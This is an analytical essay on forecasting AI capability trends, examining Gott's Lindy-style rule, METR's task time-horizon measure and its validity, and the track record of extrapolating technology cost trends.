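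Suppose a trend is $t$ years old and will last $T$ years in total. If we are looking at a random moment, the fraction $t/T$ is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next $x$ years if $T$ is at most $t + x$, which means that $t/T$ is at least $t/(t+x)$. The probability of this is

$$P(\text{ends within } x \text{ years}) = 1 - \frac{t}{t+x} = \frac{x}{t+x}.$$

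With $t = 7$ and $x = 2$, the probability is 2/9, or 22%, so Alexander's figure is correct. With $x = t$ it is one half, so the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is seven years.

Alexander also writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", which is wrong if it refers to the mean. The chance of lasting more than $x$ further years is $7/(7+x)$, which falls so slowly that the mean is infinite. If we cap the remaining life at 100 years, the mean is 19 years. With a cap of 1,000 years it is 35, and it keeps growing as the cap rises.

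Ord points out that a trend's median and mean remaining life can't both always equal its age. For the mean to always equal the age $t$, the chance of lasting more than $x$ further years would have to be $(t/(t+x))^2$. So if "on average" literally refers to the mean, a seven-year-old trend has a median remaining life of only 2.9 years and a 40% chance of ending within two years, nearly double Alexander's 22%.

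### Seven years of what?

Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting date. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another essay on his blog, lists the landmark discoveries that led to today's language models, and several of them could serve as well:

| Start of the clock | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years | Lasts at least five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 76% |
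| 2017, the transformer (the design behind language models) | 9 years | 18% | 64% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 58% |
| 2022, chatbots | 4 years | 33% | 44% |
| 2024, step-by-step reasoning | 2 years | 50% | 29% |

These figures can all be right if they describe different trends. If AI stopped improving altogether, the fast growth since 2024 would stop too, but the fast growth could also end while AI kept improving more slowly. The fast growth is therefore at least as likely to end as AI progress in general. A forecaster would be wrong to use the 22% for the older, broader trend to defend a projection of the newer, steeper one.

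Alexander's illustration supports measuring the trend's age from 2024. He imagines walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the formula gives a chance of about one in 900 million that it will erupt in the next hour. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the chance is 86%. Alexander concludes that the median wait before a mysterious trend changes shape is the time "since the last change". METR's time horizons began to double much faster in about 2024, so by this reasoning the newer doubling time has about a 50% chance of changing within two years.

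A trend can change shape by speeding up, as it did in 2024, or by slowing down. The 50% covers both possibilities, and the rule provides no way to divide it between them.

### Are we looking at a random moment?

Gott's formula assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime. He wouldn't use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. People who study METR's chart didn't arrive at a random moment either. Nobody was asking in 2019 how long the trend in time horizons would continue, and many people became interested only when the horizons grew long enough to worry them.

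Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) quotes Gott's original assumption, which covers only the interval in which the thing "can be observed". Suppose people could notice a trend only after it had run for $s$ years. The random moment then falls between $s$ and $T$, and the same derivation gives

$$P(\text{ends within } x \text{ years}) = \frac{x}{t - s + x}.$$

This estimate measures the trend's age from when people could first notice it. METR published its series in March 2025, 14 months before Alexander's essay. With that starting date, the chance that the trend would end within two years of the essay was 63%.

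In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves describes testing Gott's confidence in his rule with a set of bets. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six of the dogs were over ten years old. For each of these, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, although his rule gave each dog a 50% chance of doing so. Caves checked in 2008 and found that he would have won all six bets.

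Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, answers that the formula works for a dog chosen at random from the whole group, but not for the oldest dogs, which are special by definition. This is a fair defence, but it makes the formula harder to apply to AI, because people picked METR's trend out of many for being unusually steep, much as Caves picked out dogs that were unusually old.

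### What changes when we know the age

Caves's main objection would apply even if we did look at a random moment. Suppose that half of all new trends last exactly 8 years and the other half last 80. We would then find half of the trends in the first half of their lives, as Gott assumes. But if we learn that one of them is seven years old, it is equally likely to be of either kind, because every trend reaches that age once. It has a 50% chance of ending within a year, while Gott's rule gives 12.5%. If it were ten years old, it would be certain to last another 70 years, but the rule would give that a 12.5% chance.

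In general, if $S(t)$ is the proportion of such trends that last longer than $t$ years, a trend of age $t$ has a chance $S(t+x)/S(t)$ of lasting $x$ more. This equals Gott's $t/(t+x)$ at every age only if $S(t)$ is proportional to $1/t$. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that it makes sense to assume this only when we can't identify any time scale for the thing in question. Caves's example is a human life, whose time scale we do know. Gott's rule would give a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

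Gott's predictions have a good record. He usually gives a 95% interval, which runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. On the day his original paper appeared in 1993, 44 plays were running on and off Broadway. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within their intervals. Of the 313 world leaders in office that day, about 94% left within theirs. But these successes are easy to achieve because the intervals are so wide. For a seven-year-old AI trend, the interval runs from nine weeks to 273 years, so almost any forecast would fall inside it.

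Ord also shows that the rule can be right on average over a population and still be useless for individuals. If every year we estimated that each person would live for as many more years as they had already lived, half of all the estimates would be too high and half too low, but we would be telling small children they had a few years left and 90-year-olds they had another 90.

The forum post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* applies the rule to the wooden carts in which swimmers once changed at the beach, which were used for about 185 years. Doubling the technology's age gave an estimate within 25% of its actual lifespan during only about a quarter of that time. The same is true of anything with a fixed lifespan, because twice its age is within 25% of the total only between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through its life.

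### A better argument for the rule

Ord gives a derivation that doesn't depend on when we look. Suppose a trend has a constant hazard rate $k$, the rate at which it risks ending. If we knew $k$, its age would be irrelevant, since a trend that had survived 50 years would be no safer than a new one. But suppose we only know that $k$ lies somewhere between 0 and $K$, with every value equally likely at the start. Averaging over these values gives the probability of lasting more than $t$ years:

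$$S(t) = \frac{1}{K}\int_0^K e^{-kt}\,dk = \frac{1 - e^{-Kt}}{Kt} \approx \frac{1}{Kt}$$

When $Kt$ is large, the approximation is good and $S(t)$ is proportional to $1/t$, which is the condition for Gott's rule. Each year the trend survives is evidence against high hazard rates, so we should expect it to last longer, even though the trend itself has not become more robust.

This supports the basic idea behind Alexander's default. Kierland and Monton (2005) also defend that idea in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They criticize the details of Gott's argument but agree that, in many circumstances, an older process is more likely to have a long future.

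Ord's derivation also shows when the exact numbers fail:

- If the hazard can't be arbitrarily close to zero, the effect eventually fades. Gott's rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years. If the hazard rate is at least 5% a year, that chance is at most 4%.
- If the hazard rises in proportion to age, older trends still have longer futures, but a seven-year-old trend has about a 40% chance of ending within two years instead of 22%.
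- If the hazard rises exponentially, the effect disappears. This is what happens in human old age.

There is some reason to expect AI trends to become more likely to end the longer they last, because each further year of growth in training compute brings developers closer to the limits on money, electricity and chips. By Gott's rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 23% chance of lasting another 23 years. Even at METR's slowest doubling time, a 12-hour time horizon would by then have grown to about ten billion years. We know enough about human work to put the chance of that far below 23%.

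Gott agrees that one should use better information where it exists, and gives Bill Clinton's presidency as an example. When Gott's original paper appeared, Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the rule predicted he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more days. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the chances of re-election, death or removal gave 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. An AI forecaster can use spending plans and chip production similarly, and then has little need for Lindy's law.

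### Who has to prove what?

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who predict that AI will stop short of some level. Unless they have a causal model, they must explain why they depart from Lindy's law. The forum post *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* instead puts the burden on people who extrapolate without knowing the cause. It gives the example of a car whose driver steps on the accelerator. If the car kept gaining speed at the same rate, it would eventually exceed the speed of light.

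Lindy's law partly answers the question of how long an unexplained trend should last, because it doesn't project any trend indefinitely. Suppose a car has gone from 0 to 60 miles per hour in six seconds. The rule gives it a 50% chance of reaching 120 at the same rate of acceleration, and a chance of about one in 11 million of reaching the speed of light. But it also gives a 10% chance of reaching 600 miles per hour, which anyone who knows about cars would reject.

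The burden of proof is easier to discuss as a number. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky asks how much evidence we should demand before believing a forecast that AI will completely change the world. He suggests that people who call a claim "too wild" usually have a simple starting probability in mind that makes it look unlikely. The burden is then the amount of evidence needed to raise that probability enough for us to believe the claim.

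One of Karnofsky's starting points is a report by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then co-led. The report estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) almost entirely from how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they haven't succeeded. Its method extends Laplace's rule. If the sun has risen on each of $n$ days and we know nothing else, the rule gives a chance of $1/(n+2)$ that it will fail to rise tomorrow. The report's best guesses were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own forecasts for the same years were more than 10%, about 50% and about two thirds, though they were for transformative AI, a slightly different target.

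Raising the probability of AGI by 2060 from 13% to 50% requires evidence that is about seven times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. That is a real burden but not an enormous one, as Karnofsky set out to show. He leaves the evidence to other essays.

The report's conclusions are less sensitive to the starting date than Alexander's, because it also measures time by research effort and computing power. Karnofsky notes that even if people had been trying to build AGI since the beginning of civilization, a large part of all the effort would still fall in the coming decades. Measuring time this way makes it more plausible that AGI will arrive soon, but it also makes Alexander's trend much less likely to last. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, developers will use 15 times as much in the next two years as in all earlier years together. Gott's formula then gives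 a 94% chance that the trend ends within two years. Anyone who uses Lindy's law therefore needs a reason to measure a trend's age in years, just as anyone who extends a straight line needs a reason for their choice of axis.

Lindy's law also applies to the run of years without AGI. Researchers began trying to build it in about 1956, so by 2026 that run had lasted 70 years, and the rule gives a 9% chance that it will end within seven more. For Alexander's trend, the rule gives a 50% chance of at least seven more years of growth. If that much growth would produce AGI, the chance of AGI within seven years would have to be at least 50%, which contradicts the 9%. This is Goodman's problem again, because the past contains both regularities and Lindy's law gives no way to choose which one to project.

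Karnofsky's way of measuring the burden also applies to people who expect the trend to continue. The straight-line fit to METR's data reaches a 125-year horizon in July 2032, about six years after Alexander's essay. Counting from 2019, Lindy's law gives the trend a 54% chance of lasting that long. To be 90% confident that it will, one needs evidence that favours continuation by a factor of about 8. To be 90% confident that it won't, one needs evidence that favours an earlier end by a factor of about 10. Counting from 2024, the chance is 25%, and the same confidence requires a factor of 27 for continuation but only 3 for an earlier end.

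## Does the measure keep its meaning beyond the observed range?

Suppose METR's trend lasts until 2032 and the time horizon passes 125 years. The tasks behind the trend took people 30 hours at most, so nobody has seen what a system with a 125-year horizon can do. The trend could continue exactly as forecast even if the horizon no longer measured what it measures today.

Reading age, a measure used in schools, loses most of its meaning at high values. A child has a reading age of 12 if she reads as well as the average 12-year-old. If a six-year-old with a reading age of six gained two years of reading age every year, she would reach a reading age of 60 at 33. That number would mean very little, because 60-year-olds don't generally read better than 30-year-olds. Reading age measures ability only over the years in which people's reading improves. Similarly, a time horizon measures ability only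 where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what people take it to measure. A time horizon could have construct validity for tasks that take a few hours but not for tasks that take a few months.

### Uneven steps on METR's own tasks

METR's logistic fit assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the passes and fails of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, and fitted a spline (a smooth, flexible curve) that converts human time into difficulty. The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes.

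Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As an invented example, suppose that each doubling of human time adds a fifth of a unit of difficulty inside the flat stretch and one unit outside it, and that developers raise ability by one unit every six months. The horizon then takes four months to rise from 3 to 30 minutes and 20 months to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Someone tracking only the horizon would report a sharp slowdown, although ability grew at a constant pace.

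Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests of whether horizons are meaningful. The first, predictiveness, is whether the time a task takes humans predicts which tasks AI systems fail. If a system with a 25-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a 3-minute horizon to succeed at both 3-minute and 25-minute tasks, the eightfold difference in horizons exaggerates a small difference in ability. The second, comparability, is whether multiplying the horizon by the same factor represents the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. In METR's tasks, human time predicts failure well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so the same multiple represents different gains inside and outside that range.

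A flexible curve can overfit, so the new models were tested on held-out tasks. The 79 families of related tasks were split into five groups, and the models predicted the results in each group from the other four. They beat a version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy scores. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest systems, the old and new fits are nearly the same.

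Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth METR observed. Their model also gives each system an ability score, and after rescaling, those scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$). Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons match METR's visibly less well. METR may therefore have been measuring ability all along and reporting it in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian think this happened because each system's estimate depends on its results across the whole suite, so one short flat stretch barely affects it.

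This makes the past trend more trustworthy but forecasts in hours harder to justify. If ability is what has grown steadily, a forecaster can extend the ability scores, but needs the conversion curve to turn a future score into hours of human work. The 228 tasks determine that curve only up to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the nearly straight relation may not hold for longer tasks, and that checks on METR's linear model would not detect a change. Horizons would jump from one week to three months without unusual progress in AI if difficulty hardly rose between those lengths, and would stall there while systems kept improving at the old rate if difficulty rose steeply.

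The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update may let researchers extend the curve. But Newsroom America describes the times humans take to complete these tasks as estimates, and errors in them would distort the extended curve.

### What METR's tasks leave out

Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real work. Many critics question this, and METR concedes much of their case. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences that METR listed: the AI system doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and rarely faces serious consequences for a single mistake. Lee adds that people in real workplaces sometimes can't agree afterwards on whether someone did a task well.

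Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Simplifications that made every task easier by the same factor would leave the growth rate unchanged, as would a constant error in the human times. They are a bigger problem if they matter more for longer tasks, and there is some reason to think they do, since a month's project usually involves more people and more decisions than an afternoon's bug fix.

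Developers can train a system on any task that a program can grade. METR points out that a benchmark with automatic scoring would overestimate real-world performance unless its tasks were more realistic than the ones developers train on, which is hard to achieve. METR also mostly builds tasks that current systems fail but might manage within a year or two. This choice could favour the kinds of work where progress is fastest.

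A more basic difficulty is that the meaning of a horizon of several years is unclear. METR asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the project with no feedback at all. It says "there is no right answer", because none of METR's tasks involves interacting with a human. The two readings describe very different systems, so a forecast that horizons will reach three years in a particular month is incomplete.

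As tasks get longer, what counts as one task also becomes less clear. METR explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes a new problem. Most three-year projects probably fall between the two. If colleagues can divide such a project into week-long parts, a set of systems with horizons much shorter than three years might be able to finish it.

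### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for competition maths, science questions and competitive programming ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months, much like those for software. When systems had to operate a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double. So a forecaster can't assume that a horizon measured on one kind of work applies to another, or that the growth rate always will.

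In video understanding, the calculation produced numbers with little meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its 50% horizon would exceed 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that questions about long films often take no more steps to answer than questions about short clips. It tested another model on 3,000 questions, measuring length by only the footage needed for each answer, and found that success fell by less than one percentage point each time that length doubled, too little to distinguish from zero. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

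But these results are only weak evidence against measuring tasks by human working time, because they use video length and job price as substitutes for it. A person who can skip through a film, for example, may answer a question about it in far less time than the film takes to watch. The results do show that carelessly chosen substitutes for human time can mislead.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing human time as a measure. They had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work reported how long each task takes and whether a manager would accept the models' answers without edits. The answers met that standard 60% of the time.

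Mertens and colleagues found that longer tasks were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points from a 60% success rate. The same increase lowered the log-odds by 1.08 in METR's data. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between length and success in 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, and they conclude that the relation is "not portable across labor market domains".

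When length matters so little, a doubling time can be very misleading. Suppose progress raises the log-odds by $\delta$ a year, and each tenfold increase in length lowers them by $\beta$. At a fixed success rate, the length of task a system can do then grows by $\delta/\beta$ tenfold steps a year, so its doubling time in years is

$$D = \frac{\beta \log_{10} 2}{\delta}.$$

From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.35 log-odds a year. With a slope of $\beta = 0.27$, the doubling time is 2.8 months, close to the 2.7 that Mertens and colleagues report. With the slope they found in METR's data, the same gain would give a doubling time of 11 months. The short doubling time mostly reflects the flat curve. A forecaster who knew only that horizons in ordinary office work double every 2.7 months would expect much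 faster progress than a ten-point rise in the success rate over five quarters. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates.

The study by Mertens and colleagues has limits that METR's doesn't. The models wrote a single answer of at most 700 words, from a prompt containing all the information they needed. Workers reported task lengths from experience instead of being timed. Errors in those reports would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference from METR. The subject of the work doesn't explain the difference either, because computing and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.29, almost as flat as the average. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the kind of task matters more, since METR's tasks usually have a definite solution and theirs often don't. The format may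 matter too, because an early mistake in a long programming task can ruin everything after it, which is less likely in a one-page answer.

### Research inside AI companies

Many forecasts are about AI research, and AI companies have data on that work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks given to them by OpenAI researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention.

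In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used these data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for work without intervention. From the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's earlier results, he estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol should have had a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long. In his November follow-up, he put the real horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. By those estimates, the benchmark extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

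Naam warned in September that the figures he was comparing were not directly comparable, and some of the gap has ordinary explanations. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR times people who are new to the task. METR had estimated that an expert in a field might be up to ten times faster than its contractors. If that factor applied in full, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. Counting only successes without intervention is also a stricter standard, because a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded. Naam also inferred the four hours, rather than measuring them, from a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index double the horizon.

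Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for extrapolation. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would delay a forecast by 15 months at METR's fastest doubling time and by 2.7 years at its slowest. If horizons grow more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, the delay keeps growing. Naam bases this claim on only a few months of data from one company, OpenAI, from June to October. OpenAI reports that its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so the agents may be getting harder work within each group of task lengths.

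METR's November update supports a narrower version of Naam's point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't easily check either kind of work, so developers have found it harder to improve models at these tasks through reinforcement learning. The trend in software horizons is weak evidence about when AI systems will do such work well.

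### From a one-month horizon to an automated job

*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, grants that steady lines on graphs often continue for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows which height of the line corresponds to which ability. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Researchers could forecast perplexity, but not the value at which a model would become good at chess. The article adds that nobody knows where on such a line a system would become able to kill everyone.

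METR designed time horizons because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores "remains unclear", as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts it. Human working time is an improvement because a manager can picture four hours of programming but not a particular value of perplexity. Anyone who doubts what a four-hour horizon means can also look at the four-hour tasks that a system completed, but there are no completed tasks to examine for a horizon of many years.

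Forecasters who agree about the trend still disagree about which task length matters. METR's 2025 paper extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month time horizon, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objected that human-level AI would have to invent important new ideas, which might take a person as long as a doctorate, and predicted it would arrive between about 2030 and 2040. (In 2026 its author added a note saying that this now looked wrong.) A commenter replied that AI research contains many tasks shorter than a month, so AI systems could speed it up long before they could do a doctorate.

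Some forecasters use a 125-year threshold for automated coding. That is about 1,500 times one month, or 10.6 doublings, which would take between 2.6 and 5.7 years at METR's published rates. Two people who accept the same data, curve and doubling time could therefore disagree by years about when AI will automate coding, depending on which threshold they choose. The AI Futures Project defines its own milestone, the Automated Coder, without mentioning hours. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It would be fairly clear whether a company had reached that point, but forecasting it from METR's chart requires guessing which time horizon it corresponds to.

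To get from "a horizon of one month" to "AI can automate this job", a forecaster needs several further premises:

1. The job's tasks get harder for AI with length in roughly the way METR's tasks do. In many occupations that Mertens and colleagues studied, they don't.
2. The employer can live with the failures. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. By its formula with $\beta = 1$, a system with a 167-hour horizon reaches 98% only on tasks of up to 3.4 hours, and that figure is itself an extrapolation because METR's suite is too small to measure such high reliability.
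3. The system can get the background knowledge that an experienced employee has. METR compares the people it times to new hires and freelancers.
4. Somebody can break the job into well-defined tasks, or the system can do so itself. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write, and people set the research priorities.

Failures are less of an obstacle if an employer can predict them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely delegate the first third if they could identify those tasks, but success rates alone don't show which ones they are.

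Even if all four premises hold, employers may not replace anyone, because that also depends on costs, regulation and the rest of the job. Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

AI can also have large effects without automating a whole job. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, where people still direct much of the research. But forecasters can't infer such a speed-up from the time horizon either. METR says this would require data on how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and doing the remaining work themselves. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because even if people intervene half as often, each problem may be more complicated and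 take longer to fix.

A measure closer to the outcome would need fewer of these premises. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human researchers get the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried this measure on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each one-per-cent gain in speed. Six AI systems had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The volunteers had made training 33 times faster, which would take nearly $900,000 of labour at that rate. METR calls its cost estimate very uncertain, and newer systems may do much better. Still, a trend in expenditure horizons would be more direct evidence of whether a company can hand over its research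 to AI than a trend in hours is.

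## How have past extrapolations turned out?

People have been extending technology trends for decades, and many of their target dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked. If trends of a certain kind have usually continued, that is some evidence that another trend of the same kind will. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes this argument for AI, noting that extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighbouring areas such as computer chips but can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

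Learning from past extrapolations requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that their frequencies are informative. The choice of class makes a large difference even when it is made honestly, and forecasters who choose it after seeing how the cases turned out can get almost any answer they like. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviewed MIT Technology Review magazine's predictions of breakthrough technologies and judged them poor. It suggests that people might predict better by monitoring technologies that are already improving rapidly, as computer chips did for decades. A forecast of AI capabilities is both a published prediction about new technology, a class that did badly in that study, and an extrapolated performance trend, a class with a better record.

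### Simulated forecasts of technology costs

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It simulates past forecasts by hindcasting, which means fitting a curve to the data up to a starting year and comparing the curve's predictions with the costs that followed. It repeats this for every possible starting year and target year.

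They compared six formulas this way. Wright's law, which predicts costs from total production, did best, but Moore's law, which predicts them from the date alone, was close behind. A formula combining the two fitted the past data well but predicted so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison.

The two laws performed about equally well because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and they make the same predictions when production grows that way. The database had too few technologies whose production had stopped growing exponentially to test the laws separately. So the good record of extrapolating by date comes from industries that kept expanding. It supports extending an AI trend while developers keep increasing their computing power at the usual rate, but it provides very little evidence about what happens after that.

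The errors also grew quickly the further ahead the forecast was. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow like this. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Each shock has a permanent effect on the cost, so the forecast starts from the latest cost instead of from a fitted line.

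Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ yearly changes and predicts the cost $\tau$ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error is

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

measured in squared multiples of the estimated size of a yearly shock. The $\tau$ comes from future shocks, which nobody can avoid. The $\tau^2/m$ comes from misjudging the drift, an error that a longer record reduces. The fraction in front allows for error in estimating how large the shocks are. Taking square roots gives the typical error in multiples of a yearly shock:

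| Years ahead | Five yearly changes | Sixteen yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

For solar panels, a typical yearly shock was about 15%. By this formula, a ten-year forecast from sixteen yearly changes would typically miss by a factor of about 1.9. That error is large, but the forecast is still useful because the trend lowers the cost by a factor of 2.7 over the same ten years.

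Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 simulated forecasts for 53 technologies. Most of the forecasts used only six years of data, and they reached up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew the further ahead the forecast, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted and actual errors agreed well.

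Their forecasts improved steadily as the window of past data grew from four yearly changes to sixteen, so for these technologies the older data were usually worth keeping. The forecasts showed no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress up to eleven years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

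### Is AI the same kind of case?

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. They judged this on each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A technology that improved for some years and then stalled might have been removed, along with its failed forecasts. Their study therefore shows how well extrapolation works for technologies that kept improving, and is weaker evidence about a technology that is improving now but might stop.

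Nuclear power is one of the technologies they left out. It and solar panels both came into commercial use in the 1950s, but its cost rose two- or threefold while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of more than 2,000. For decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, so the experts did no better than a trend line.

AI time horizons also grow faster than anything in the sample. The fastest of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year, while METR's original doubling time of 207 days implies 3.4-fold growth per year. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Across the sample, the yearly shocks were about three quarters as large as the yearly trend. If that relation held for time horizons, a one-year forecast based on six years of data would typically miss by a factor of about four. This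 calculation is itself an extrapolation, but it gives a rough standard for judging METR's forecasts.

### Damped trends

Forecasters in business and economics often don't extend a trend in a straight line. They damp it, which means they assume that each future step will be smaller than the one before by a constant fraction. If the latest value is $\ell$, the latest step is $b$ and the damping factor is $\phi$, the forecast $h$ steps ahead is

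$$\ell + b\,(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h).$$

With $\phi = 1$ this is a straight line. With any smaller $\phi$ the forecast levels off.

The main evidence for damping comes from the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized since 1982. Entrants get the early part of many data series, such as sales, prices and production, and forecast the rest, which the organizers hold back to check the forecasts. The third competition used 3,003 series. Damped trends were more accurate on average than undamped ones, especially for forecasts further ahead.

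Damping makes an enormous difference when the series is a logarithm. Suppose an AI time horizon has been doubling every four months and a forecaster chooses $\phi = 0.9$ per four-month step:

| Time ahead | Undamped growth | Damped growth |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8-fold | 5.4-fold |
| Three years | 512-fold | 46-fold |
| Five years | 33,000-fold | 142-fold |

The damped forecast can never exceed 512-fold growth. No AI data support a damping factor of 0.9 rather than 0.95 or 1 (no damping), and most series in the competitions were very unlike a technology with rapidly growing investment. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found no clear need for damping over the first eleven years. The competitions are therefore a reason to distrust straight-line extrapolation over long horizons, but they don't establish how much to damp an AI forecast.

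### Solar power, birth rates and airspeed

People arguing about AI trends cite memorable examples more often than they cite these studies. Alexander collects several in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, two of which support his claim that forecasters expect growth or decline to level off too early. Official energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that the amount of solar power added each year would level off, but it kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling. South Korea's may have stopped falling last year, but Alexander says Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

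His other example is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines, with each new type taking over as the last reached its limit. The record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres per hour since 1976 because nobody has had enough reason to pay for something faster. Anyone who had extended the curve from 1950 to 1976 would have expected much faster aircraft by now.

These examples show that trends can continue despite expert doubts and that they can end, but we can't infer from them how often either happens. People remember solar power because the official forecasts were badly wrong, but nobody keeps a list of the cases in which experts correctly predicted that growth would level off.

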